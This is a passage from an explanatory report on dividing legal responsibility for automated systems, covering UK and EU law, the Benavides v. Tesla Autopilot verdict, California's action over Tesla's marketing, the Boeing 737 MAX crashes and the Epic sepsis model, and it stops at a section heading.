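| Licensed operator | A firm running vehicles that need nobody on board to take over | Detecting and dealing with problems during a journey |
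| User-in-charge | A person in the vehicle who could control it but is not doing so | Being fit to drive, and taking over when the vehicle asks |

Every authorised vehicle has a self-driving entity, named on a public register. The entity must appoint a manager responsible for the information it gives regulators, and withholding safety information can be a crime. Regulators can also penalise the entity for the vehicle's traffic offences.

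The user-in-charge has immunity from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives itself, but she remains responsible for matters such as insurance and her own fitness to drive. If the vehicle signals her to take over, it must give her enough time. Once that time has passed, she is responsible as a driver again, even if she has not touched the wheel. The vehicle must also be able to cope safely if she does not respond.

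The UK Act also covers crashes just after a handover. Suppose a self-driving car is heading for a stopped lorry and its user takes the wheel half a second before impact. Because she is driving when the car hits the lorry, she might face prosecution under ordinary rules. The Act protects her if the crash resulted from what the car did earlier and her driving after taking over met the standard of a careful and competent driver. This prevents a last-second handover from making her what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

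*Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains that insurers cover civil claims from other road users under a 2018 Act. People injured by the vehicle therefore do not have to prove which part of the software failed. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever caused the crash. A minister may also order a self-driving entity or operator to make amends if it has broken the rules and road users have suffered loss, damage or "annoyance".

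None of these protections apply to the delivery drivers' lane-centring system, because the driver must watch the road throughout. She keeps all of a driver's legal duties, though she may be no better able to take over than the user of a self-driving car. The Act does help her by restricting marketing. Ministers may reserve certain words for authorised vehicles, and a business commits an offence if its communications are likely to confuse users about whether a vehicle can safely drive itself, even if no one crashes.

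Most of this scheme still needs detailed regulations. Carrilho, writing for the website Net Zero Compare in September 2026, reports that the government is aiming for implementation in 2027. Until a minister authorises a vehicle, nobody using it can claim the immunity.

### Provider and deployer in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, defines roles that apply across many industries. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. For the diabetes predictor, the developer is the provider and the clinic is the deployer. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which would probably include the predictor because it is medical software. The Act leaves most requirements for cars to separate vehicle-approval laws.

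| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of the system | Test it and explain its accuracy and known risks | Follow the instructions |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to do so |
| Logs | Build in automatic recording, and keep any logs under its control | Keep any logs under its control |
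| Faults | Monitor the system in use and correct it | Watch for risks and report them |

A deployer can become a provider, for example by substantially modifying a high-risk system or putting its own name on it. A clinic that had the predictor retrained for a different job could therefore take on the developer's duties.

Article 14, on human oversight, mentions automation bias by name. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to remain aware of this bias, to interpret or disregard the output, and to stop the system.

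Awareness is a weak safeguard on its own. A developer might claim to meet the requirement by adding a paragraph on automation bias to the manual, and a clinician who had read it could still accept a wrong prediction. The deployer's duty to provide support may be a stronger safeguard. If a clinic gives a clinician ten minutes per patient and checking the prediction takes eight, she has evidence that the clinic fell short, and not just her own judgement.

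The minimum period for keeping logs may also be too short for the predictor. Both parties must keep logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The predictor estimates what will happen over the next six months, so a patient could have a heart attack in the last week and complain two months later. By then, a clinic that kept logs only for the minimum period might have deleted the record of the prediction. A regulator could cite the system's purpose to demand longer storage, but the clinic would do better to base the period on when a patient could first discover a mistake.

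These duties will now apply later than planned. The AI Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026 to listed uses, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval. The National Law Review reported that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Companies have longer to prepare, but until the rules apply, a clinic that wants these safeguards may have to ask for them in its contract.

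### The Key Largo crash

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida jury divided responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) gives the facts both sides accepted before the trial and the points they disputed.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near Key Largo with Autopilot on. Its cruise control had limited the car to 45 mph, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. The car displayed a message saying that the cruise control would not brake. About a minute later he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

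The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alert and did not apply its emergency brakes. Autopilot showed a visual alert and switched off about 1.65 seconds before impact. At 62 mph the car covered about 46 metres in that time. It would have needed 55 metres to stop under the hard braking assumed earlier, so a driver who braked the instant the alert appeared would still have hit the Tahoe at about 25 mph. But McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at that speed.

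McGee testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job, but according to the plaintiffs, he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle. He had probably watched online videos about the car, including one that showed people driving it without their hands. There was no evidence that he had seen a commercial in which Tesla said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons.

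Tesla had records of how he drove. He had received 23 "strikeouts" in three months, each making Autopilot unavailable because he had ignored its warnings. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again. He had already received one strikeout on the day of the crash, and one more warning chime would have triggered another. Tesla had not given him extra training or significantly restricted his use of Autopilot.

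The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had further safeguards: a restriction to suitable roads, a camera to check whether the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. They also claimed that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. The owner's manual stated that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for motorways and similar roads, but the software let McGee use it on a rural road with junctions.

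### From the jury's percentages to $243 million

*Benavides* combined two of the approaches. The design claim was based on strict liability, so the plaintiffs had to show a defect but not that Tesla had been careless. Once the jury found Tesla liable, it had to divide responsibility between Tesla and McGee, who was not on trial because he had already settled.

In August 2025 the jury assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility and McGee 67%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, which cover the plaintiffs' losses, as $19.5 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. *Tesla Argues It Deserves a New Florida Trial* gives the total verdict as $329 million before the division between Tesla and McGee.

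| | Estate | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | $59m | $70m | $129m |
| McGee's 67% | $39.5m | $46.9m | $86.4m |
| Tesla's 33% | $19.5m | $23.1m | $42.6m |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | | | $200m |
| Tesla's total | | | $242.6m |

Punitive damages are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. The jury did not reduce them for McGee's share of the fault because they concerned only Tesla's conduct. They make up 82% of what Tesla owes, so the percentage of fault affected the total much less than a reader of the headline might expect. If the jury had assigned Tesla 50% of the fault, Tesla would owe only about $22 million more.

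Dividing compensation this way can leave injured people with less than they were awarded. In Florida each party generally pays only its own share, so the plaintiffs could not make Tesla pay McGee's share of $86.4 million, and few private drivers have that much money or insurance.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In an earlier motion that set out most of its case, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash, that no car in 2019 could have prevented it, and that any punitive damages should be much smaller. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment. If the court doesn't, they want it to cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

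| Possible outcome | Tesla would pay |
|---|---|
| The judgment stands | $242.6m |
| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's share of compensation | $170.3m |
| Punitive damages capped at Tesla's share of compensation | $85.1m |
| No punitive damages | $42.6m |
| No liability | $0 |

The plaintiffs replied that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that Autopilot's marketing misled McGee and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). On 9 November 2026, Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

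Causation is the hardest part of the plaintiffs' case. People also drop phones in cars without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without it. One of the plaintiffs' experts conceded that she had no scientific study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused users. The surveys of product names described earlier would have helped her little, because they mostly asked newcomers, and McGee had owned his car for three months.

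Tesla's claim about the technology of 2019 is stronger for some safeguards than for others. Tesla pointed out that the experts had found no comparable car with all three safeguards. But Cadillac's Super Cruise already used a camera to monitor the driver, and it worked only on mapped motorways. After an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB had also asked six manufacturers, including Tesla, to limit such systems to suitable conditions and monitor drivers better. Automatic braking for a vehicle parked off the road was technically much harder.

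### The safety people are entitled to expect

Under the EU's product liability rules, a person injured in a similar crash would have to prove damage, a defect, and a causal link between the two, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide "the safety that a person is entitled to expect", or that the law requires.

The word "entitled" means that the test is what the public may reasonably expect. A driver would not win just by proving she sincerely believed it was safe to sleep in a partially automated car, and a manufacturer cannot rely only on what its engineers knew the product could do. The court considers how the manufacturer presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it, and which safety rules applied.

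Advertising can therefore raise the legal standard a product must meet, even when the hardware is unchanged. Suppose two manufacturers buy the same lane-centring system, which loses track of the lane when the sun is low. One calls it "LaneHelp" and shows a driver with both hands on the wheel. The other calls it "RelaxDrive" and shows a driver pouring coffee. After identical crashes, a court could find that the public was entitled to expect more of RelaxDrive.

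The introductory text of the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, states that a warning cannot by itself make an otherwise defective product safe. It also treats some misuse as foreseeable, including mistakes people make with machinery because they lose concentration. A manufacturer that knows drivers become complacent will therefore struggle to argue that their inattention was unforeseeable.

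The revised directive replaces one from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Several changes make it easier to use against the maker of an automated system.

| Subject | Rule in the revised directive |
|---|---|
| Software | Counts as a product, whether sold alone or as part of a machine |
| Updates | The manufacturer may be liable for a defect caused by an update, or by a missing safety update, while it controls the software |
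| Evidence | A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible |
| Refusal to disclose | The court presumes that the product was defective, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise |
| Technical complexity | The court can presume a defect or causal link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove |

The rules on evidence matter because the manufacturer often controls the log. In the Florida case, the two sides disputed how Tesla had handled data from McGee's car, and Tesla complained that this dispute had prejudiced the jury. A presumption of defect gives manufacturers a reason to preserve and produce the data promptly.

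Under the directive, someone else's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes an injured person. If a European court found that a defect and a careless driver had together injured two bystanders, the bystanders could recover all their compensation from the manufacturer, which could then try to recover part of it from the driver. With the Florida jury's figures, the manufacturer would owe the bystanders $129 million instead of $42.6 million. This comparison shows only how liability is divided, because European courts usually award far less for such injuries and the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

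A driver hurt in her own car is in a weaker position, because a court can reduce her compensation if she was careless. In most member states, the manufacturer can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. A later, safer model does not prove that the earlier one was defective.

Florida uses a similar idea as one of its two tests for a defective design. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, explains that the consumer-expectations test compares a product with what an ordinary consumer would expect in intended or foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, courts consider whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Under both tests, Florida courts judge a product by the knowledge available when the company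 made it.

### California's action over Tesla's names

All of these lawsuits start after a harm. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, instead acted against marketing language that could cause overtrust. In *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), it announced that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading because the systems needed a driver's supervision. Tesla's website had also promised trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

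An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025. According to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026), Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016. The judge concluded that the company had followed a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" and proposed a 30-day suspension of its licences to manufacture and sell cars. The DMV adopted the findings in December but reduced the penalty. It let Tesla keep manufacturing and gave the company 60 days to stop misusing "Autopilot" or face a suspension of sales.

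Tesla stopped using the term "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided the suspension, as the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* confirms. It had already renamed its other system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Tesla sued the DMV on 13 February 2026. According to Tech Times' *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Autopilot, Full Self-Driving Marketing Restrictions* (2026), the company called the decision unconstitutional, said it had told buyers several times that the cars were not autonomous, and argued that the DMV had not shown that the names misled anyone.

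The DMV did not have to connect the names to a particular crash, whereas the plaintiffs in *Benavides* struggled to show which advertisements McGee had seen. A regulator can also change what every future buyer in the state hears, while the verdict compensates two families. But the marketing in the DMV's case began in May 2021, more than four years before the decision, and the new name may come too late for buyers who heard the earlier claims and still own the cars.

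Buyers who want their money back have a harder task. In October 2026 a US appeals court threw out an order that had let Tesla customers in California sue together over self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). A buyer who paid several thousand dollars for a feature could spend more than that on a lawyer. If nobody can afford to sue, a regulator may be the only one able to correct the advertising.

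### Certainty, deterrence and the cost to new products

Naming roles in advance offers the most certainty. A user-in-charge can find out before a journey whether she may look away and who will answer for the car's driving. But the categories have to fit the technology, and a partially automated car falls outside Britain's scheme even if it drives itself well enough that its owner stops watching. The scheme is also slow to set up, with at least three years between the Act and the government's target date.

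Courts can deal with a combination of product name, driver alert and road that no lawmaker foresaw, but they can take years to do so. More than seven years after the Key Largo crash, nobody knows what Tesla will have to pay. It is also hard to predict the outcome of one case from another. The Miami jury in the Key Largo case awarded $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages on evidence that Tesla considers materially identical.

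How a law divides the cost of harm also affects which safeguards are worth paying for. Suppose a better alert would cost a manufacturer $5 million and prevent $9 million of harm. If courts assign the manufacturer a third of the responsibility, the alert saves it an expected $3 million in damages, for a net loss of $2 million. If the manufacturer has to compensate people for the whole harm, the alert saves it a net $4 million. Punitive damages could also make the alert worth fitting, but a company cannot plan around an award that might be $200 million or nothing.

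This example supports holding the manufacturer liable for the whole harm only if it has the cheapest remedy. Drivers must still have a reason to keep their phones out of reach, and they do even when the manufacturer pays an injured bystander in full, because they can be hurt, prosecuted or made to reimburse the manufacturer for part of the damages.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that the *Benavides* verdict works as a tax on innovation. A manufacturer that offers one safety feature risks liability for omitting three others, so it may offer none. The Chamber adds that extra features bring their own dangers. A car that brakes for objects beside the road will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the vehicle behind may hit it.

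The objection about false alarms is a good reason to be careful before requiring more automatic braking, but a much weaker reason not to keep Autosteer off roads that Tesla's own manual described as unsuitable for it. Curley reported in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026) that an association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages better and safer products. Both the association and the Chamber have an interest in the answer, and the Chamber's argument rests on predictions about what companies will do. A comparison of the safeguards manufacturers added or withdrew after large verdicts would be useful evidence.

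A regulator's order can also affect far more cars than a verdict. After an NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled its cars to change how Autopilot supervised drivers. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought the change would probably have suspended McGee's access to Autopilot before the crash. But NHTSA noted 20 crashes after the recall and opened a new investigation into whether the remedy was adequate, so someone still has to check whether an order worked.

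### Whether a contract can pass responsibility on

A company can use a contract to pass on some of the costs that a law assigns to it. The contract may require the customer to check every output, or to reimburse the company for any claim, which is called an indemnity. An indemnity can be reasonable between two large firms that both have lawyers and insurance, especially if the firm that promises to pay also controls the risk. For example, a camera supplier might indemnify a car maker against faults in the cameras.

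The same clause can be unfair when businesses pass it down a chain of contracts. Suppose a manufacturer sells vans to a delivery company on condition that the company covers all claims about lane centring. The company then hires self-employed drivers whose contracts make them pay for any damage. A van drifts out of its lane in low sun and injures a cyclist, who wins €1 million from the manufacturer.

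The revised directive stops the manufacturer from using a contract to reduce what it owes the cyclist, but not from claiming the money back from the delivery company, which may then claim it from the driver. If she has €20,000 in savings, she could lose all of it and cover only 2% of the bill. She has become a liability sink, even though she never saw the test results and could not negotiate the terms.

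Other laws may protect the driver. Many countries limit what an employer can recover from a careless employee, and courts can refuse to enforce some unfair terms. These protections vary by country, and she may have fewer of them if a court accepts that she was really self-employed.

Contracts have less effect on duties owed to a regulator. The developer of the diabetes predictor could make the clinic promise to check every prediction, but the developer would still have to meet the AI Act's design and logging requirements once they apply. A British self-driving entity cannot transfer its obligations to a passenger through the terms of sale.

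An organisation asked to accept an indemnity clause should check whether it has the knowledge, time, means, authority and incentive to prevent the harm, and whether its insurance covers the indemnity. If the delivery company cannot see the low-sun test results, it should ask for them or refuse the clause. A regulator reviewing the manufacturer's safety case could also ask for these contracts, because they show who will pay if the safety case is wrong.

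## How aviation and medicine divide responsibility

The law assigned most safety tasks in aviation decades ago. A manufacturer has to show that a new aircraft is safe, a national authority approves it, and an airline trains and tests the pilots. The division is looser in medicine, where some hospital software reaches clinicians without any regulator examining it. In both fields, organisations have caused problems by trusting each other too much.

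### How the Boeing 737 MAX software failed

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta. Less than five months later, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. All 346 people on the two flights died. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, a new version of a model that dates from 1967.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push its nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. Boeing therefore added MCAS, software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigator, explains in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that MCAS also made the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

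MCAS took its angle-of-attack reading from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. On the Lion Air flight that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, so the software kept lowering the nose of an aircraft that was in no danger of stalling. Pilots could interrupt it with switches on the control wheel, but it started again five seconds after they let go. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.81 degrees in three seconds, so it could reach its limit of 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds.

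The captain held the aircraft's altitude by repeatedly countering these movements. He then handed control to the first officer without explaining what he had been doing. The first officer did not use the switches enough and was soon pulling on the control column with 103 pounds of force while the aircraft descended.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four assumptions behind Boeing's safety assessment: pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counteract it with the normal controls; doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength; they would immediately adjust the stabiliser to relieve the force on the column; and they would follow memorised procedures. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all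 its models.

According to KNKT, Boeing expected pilots to respond within three seconds. That was a fairly good estimate of how soon they would pull back on the column, but not of how long they would take to work out what was wrong. The Lion Air captain pulled back in less than two seconds, and the captain on the same aircraft's previous flight, which had the same fault, reacted in two to three. But that earlier crew needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem, even with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit.

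Boeing's simulator tests could not reveal this difference because they moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have done, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that might set MCAS off. The test pilots therefore did not experience the other effects of a faulty sensor, including a shaking control column that warns of a stall and messages that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews of both accident flights had to deal with all of these at once. The NTSB compared their situation to that of Air France Flight 447, whose crew also received a series of messages that did not help them find the cause.

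Boeing also had a warning from one of its own test pilots, who in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Federal guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. No rule required Boeing to share the test result.

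Boeing expected pilots to cope with an unwanted MCAS activation, so it rated the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". A higher rating would have required Boeing to analyse systematically how the system could fail, which KNKT thinks could have exposed the reliance on one sensor. Because Boeing expected pilots to cope, it also accepted that single sensor, which made it more likely that they would have to.

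Boeing's risk calculations also left out human error, although the crew was the main safeguard. For example, if a false reading affects one flight in 500,000, a fleet making a million flights a year can expect two false readings annually. These would cause no crashes if every crew recovered, but one a year if half the crews failed. Investigators described three flights on which a false reading triggered MCAS, and two of them crashed. Three flights are too few to establish a failure rate, but the crashes show that pilots do not always recover.

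Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, raising its limit from an original maximum of 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees at low speed. KNKT found that the simulator tests had covered only the lower figure. The NTSB reports that pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator after the change in 2016 and that Boeing kept the same hazard rating. The accounts are hard to reconcile, but in both, Boeing never tested how pilots would respond to a failed sensor and all the alerts it would trigger.

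### Who relied on whom

The crashes involved at least six cases of one party relying on another's work.

| Who relied | On whom | For what | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Pilots | Correcting MCAS at once | Several alerts hid the cause |
| FAA | Boeing | Reporting important changes | Some FAA officials did not know that MCAS had become more powerful |
| Pilots | Boeing's manuals | Describing the aircraft's systems | The manuals did not explain MCAS |
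| Pilots and mechanics | Boeing's alert for disagreeing sensors | Revealing a bad sensor | It did not work on aircraft without an optional gauge |
| Lion Air's mechanics | A repair shop in Florida | A correctly calibrated sensor | The sensor was about 21 degrees out |
| The accident crew | The previous crew's log | Known faults | The log left out the shaking column and the procedure that had stopped MCAS |

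Some of the missing information was left out deliberately. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found 2013 minutes showing that Boeing employees planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have a "greater certification and training impact". In March 2016, hours after two senior managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about that version. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

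The FAA also depended on Boeing for part of the certification. Under delegated certification, the FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to check on its behalf that a design meets the rules. These employees know the aircraft well, and the FAA would need far more engineers without them, but the manufacturer still pays them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

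In 2015 one of these employees asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing went ahead with the single sensor. In 2016 one of the employees raised concerns about repeated activation but did not inform the FAA. By the capacity test described earlier, they had the knowledge to do their task but may have lacked the authority and the incentive.

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Republican members called it "partisan", as Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* noted. The report's technical findings are consistent with those of the Indonesian and American investigators. Its judgements about Boeing's motives need more caution, although they rest partly on Boeing's own documents.

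KNKT also found faults at the airline and its maintenance company. A mechanic in Denpasar who fitted the replacement sensor supplied photographs as proof that he had tested it, but they showed a different aircraft. Later tests confirmed that a proper check would have detected the error. The first officer's training records already showed that he had difficulty handling the aircraft. Lion Air's safety office did not notice the report on the previous flight because it arrived outside office hours, and the aircraft crashed the next morning.

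The second crash shows that a warning can achieve little when the design stays the same. In November 2018 the FAA had ordered an expanded procedure for pilots facing a false sensor reading. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches that cut power to the stabiliser, and appear to have used them. But the nose was already too low, so they had to keep pulling back on the control column. The flight data suggest that the power was back on about half a minute before impact, and MCAS then lowered the nose again.

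### What changed after the crashes

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. The revised MCAS compares readings from both sensors and acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep. Pilots now also need simulator training. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which changed how manufacturers and the FAA share the work of certification.

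| Weakness | Change in the 2020 law |
|---|---|
| The FAA lacked information about MCAS | Manufacturers must disclose systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew |
| Nobody tested the assumptions about pilots properly | The FAA must check assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates decisions on critical design features |
| Employees who certified for the FAA felt pressure | The FAA approves these employees, and managers who interfere with their work face penalties |

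These rules address specific failures in the MAX case, but Congress later softened another part of the law. The 737 lacked a modern alerting system that helps crews decide which warning to deal with first. The 2020 law would have required one on any airliner certified after December 2022. Shortly before that deadline, Congress exempted the MAX versions not yet certified in return for other safety improvements, including another source of data on the wing's angle.

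In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the law made 53 recommendations about Boeing's safety culture and found that some employees still doubted they could report problems without retaliation. The FAA has since required large manufacturers to run a formal system for finding and managing safety risks. In 2019 the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft, and in September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again. Few new designs have gone through certification under the law, so it is too early to tell how thoroughly the FAA now tests manufacturers' assumptions about pilots.

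### Just culture and the separation from the courts

Investigators learned about the MAX partly from people who gave them information that could have been used against those people in court. Under international aviation rules, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents. KNKT therefore warns that using its reports for any other purpose could be misleading, and it lists nine contributing factors in chronological order, not by importance.

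Just culture applies a similar principle to everyday work. An organisation does not punish people for honest mistakes that someone with their training and experience might make, but it does punish gross negligence and deliberate violations. A mechanic who reports misreading an unclear diagram should be safe from punishment, but one who invents a test result should not. The US has used a version of this since 1976. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA, though this protection may not cover crimes or accidents.

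For this to work, investigators must be independent of the regulator and the courts. The NTSB told a Senate committee that it neither sets operating standards nor certifies aircraft, so it could criticise the FAA's approval of the MAX without judging its own work. Investigators also need legal protection for witness statements and cockpit recordings, or people will stop talking to them. Courts must therefore collect their own evidence, although they can usually examine the wreckage and question the same witnesses.

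After the MAX crashes, the safety recommendations did not depend on a verdict, so they came years before the criminal case ended. The NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations in September 2019, six months after the second crash. They included testing how pilots respond when a failure sets off all the alerts it could cause. The criminal case against Boeing for deceiving the FAA began with a $2.5 billion settlement in January 2021 and ended in November 2025, when a judge dismissed the charge after a second agreement. A jury had acquitted the only individual to stand trial, a former Boeing pilot.

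A no-blame investigation does not give bereaved families the accountability they may want. It works best for mistakes by individuals, since a company's decision to withhold information is harder to treat as an honest mistake. Just culture also depends on people believing in it, and the employees in Boeing's survey who feared the consequences of speaking up had little reason to rely on the official policy.

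### The Epic sepsis model

Medicine has an equally well-known case of organisations relying on an untested claim. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if they get antibiotics early. Epic, an American company that makes patient-record software, developed a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although Epic had published little about how well it worked and the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, had not reviewed it.

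*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. It reported the model's performance at the alert level the hospital used.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Stays that would trigger an alert | 6,971 (18%) |
| Alerts that were correct | 843 (12%) |
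| Sepsis cases missed | 1,709 (67%) |
| Sepsis cases that the model caught and clinicians had not treated in time | 183 (7%) |

Clinicians would have had to respond to about 38 alerts for each case they had not already treated in time. The model's overall score for distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents. A hospital that believed Epic's figures would have overtrusted the model before any clinician saw an alert. The cases the model missed also matter for automation bias, because a nurse may take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is safe.

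Epic objected that the researchers had not adjusted the model to the hospital, as customers should before using it. This is a reasonable criticism of the study, which covered only one hospital, but it also means that hundreds of hospitals were responsible for a crucial safety task that many had no staff to do. In 2022 Epic revised the model and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients before use.

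A later study from Michigan, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024), found that the model scored 0.87 when predictions from the whole hospital stay were counted. The score fell to 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 for those made before a clinician had ordered a blood test for infection. The model may partly have been detecting that clinicians already suspected sepsis. If so, clinicians who treated an alert as a second opinion were relying partly on their own suspicion.

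### How regulators treat automation bias

A sepsis model passes from its maker to a hospital and then to a clinician. A regulator is involved only if the law treats the model as a medical device. In the US, decision-support software is exempt from device regulation if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

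In its 2022 guidance, the FDA cited automation bias to explain where the exemption should end. It argued that people are more likely to accept a single specific answer than a list of options, and are less able to check it when time is short. It therefore treated software that warns of sepsis as a device. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance for some software that gives a single recommendation, but the legal condition about independent review remains.

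That condition concerns what a clinician could review, but she may not have time to review it, as with the diabetes predictor. The hospital may therefore need to monitor an exempt product more closely, since no regulator has tested whether clinicians check its advice.

British device law requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of mistakes in use, but it does not mention automation bias. In 2021 the MHRA, the British regulator that oversees manufacturers, joined the FDA and the Canadian regulator in recommending that developers assess how well the clinician and the AI perform together, instead of testing the AI alone. The recommendation is not binding, but it fits the lesson from the MAX that Boeing could not judge the software without knowing how pilots would respond.

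England's health service also divides safety tasks in a way that other sectors could copy. Under its clinical safety standards, the manufacturer of a health IT system and the organisation that uses it must each appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer, keep a record of hazards and write a safety case. If a sepsis model depends on local adjustment, the manufacturer's officer should record that as a hazard and the hospital's officer should state who will make the adjustment.

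### What jurors think of radiologists who disagree with AI

Clinicians also have to consider how a court would judge their decisions. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues had about 1,300 American adults act as jurors. Each read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer on a scan. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether the jurors learned how often the AI made mistakes.

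| What jurors read | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how rarely it misses one | 34% | 56% |
| AI found it | 73% | 79% |
| AI found it, and jurors learned how often it raises false alarms | 49% | 73% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but jurors were more likely to side with the patient if the AI had been right. They were not clearly more lenient when the radiologist had agreed with an AI that was wrong than when she had used no AI. A radiologist who knew these results might report anything the AI flagged, even if she disagreed. Fear of a lawsuit would then encourage the automation bias that regulators want to reduce, and more healthy patients would undergo unnecessary tests.

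Information about false alarms made a large difference in the brain-bleed case but only a small one in the cancer case. Lawyers would probably dispute such figures at a real trial. The participants decided without hearing experts or discussing the case with other jurors, and none of them judged a case in which a false alarm harmed a patient. The experiment is good evidence that an AI's correct answer makes a radiologist's mistake look worse, but it cannot show how many real cases would end differently.

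### The two sectors compared

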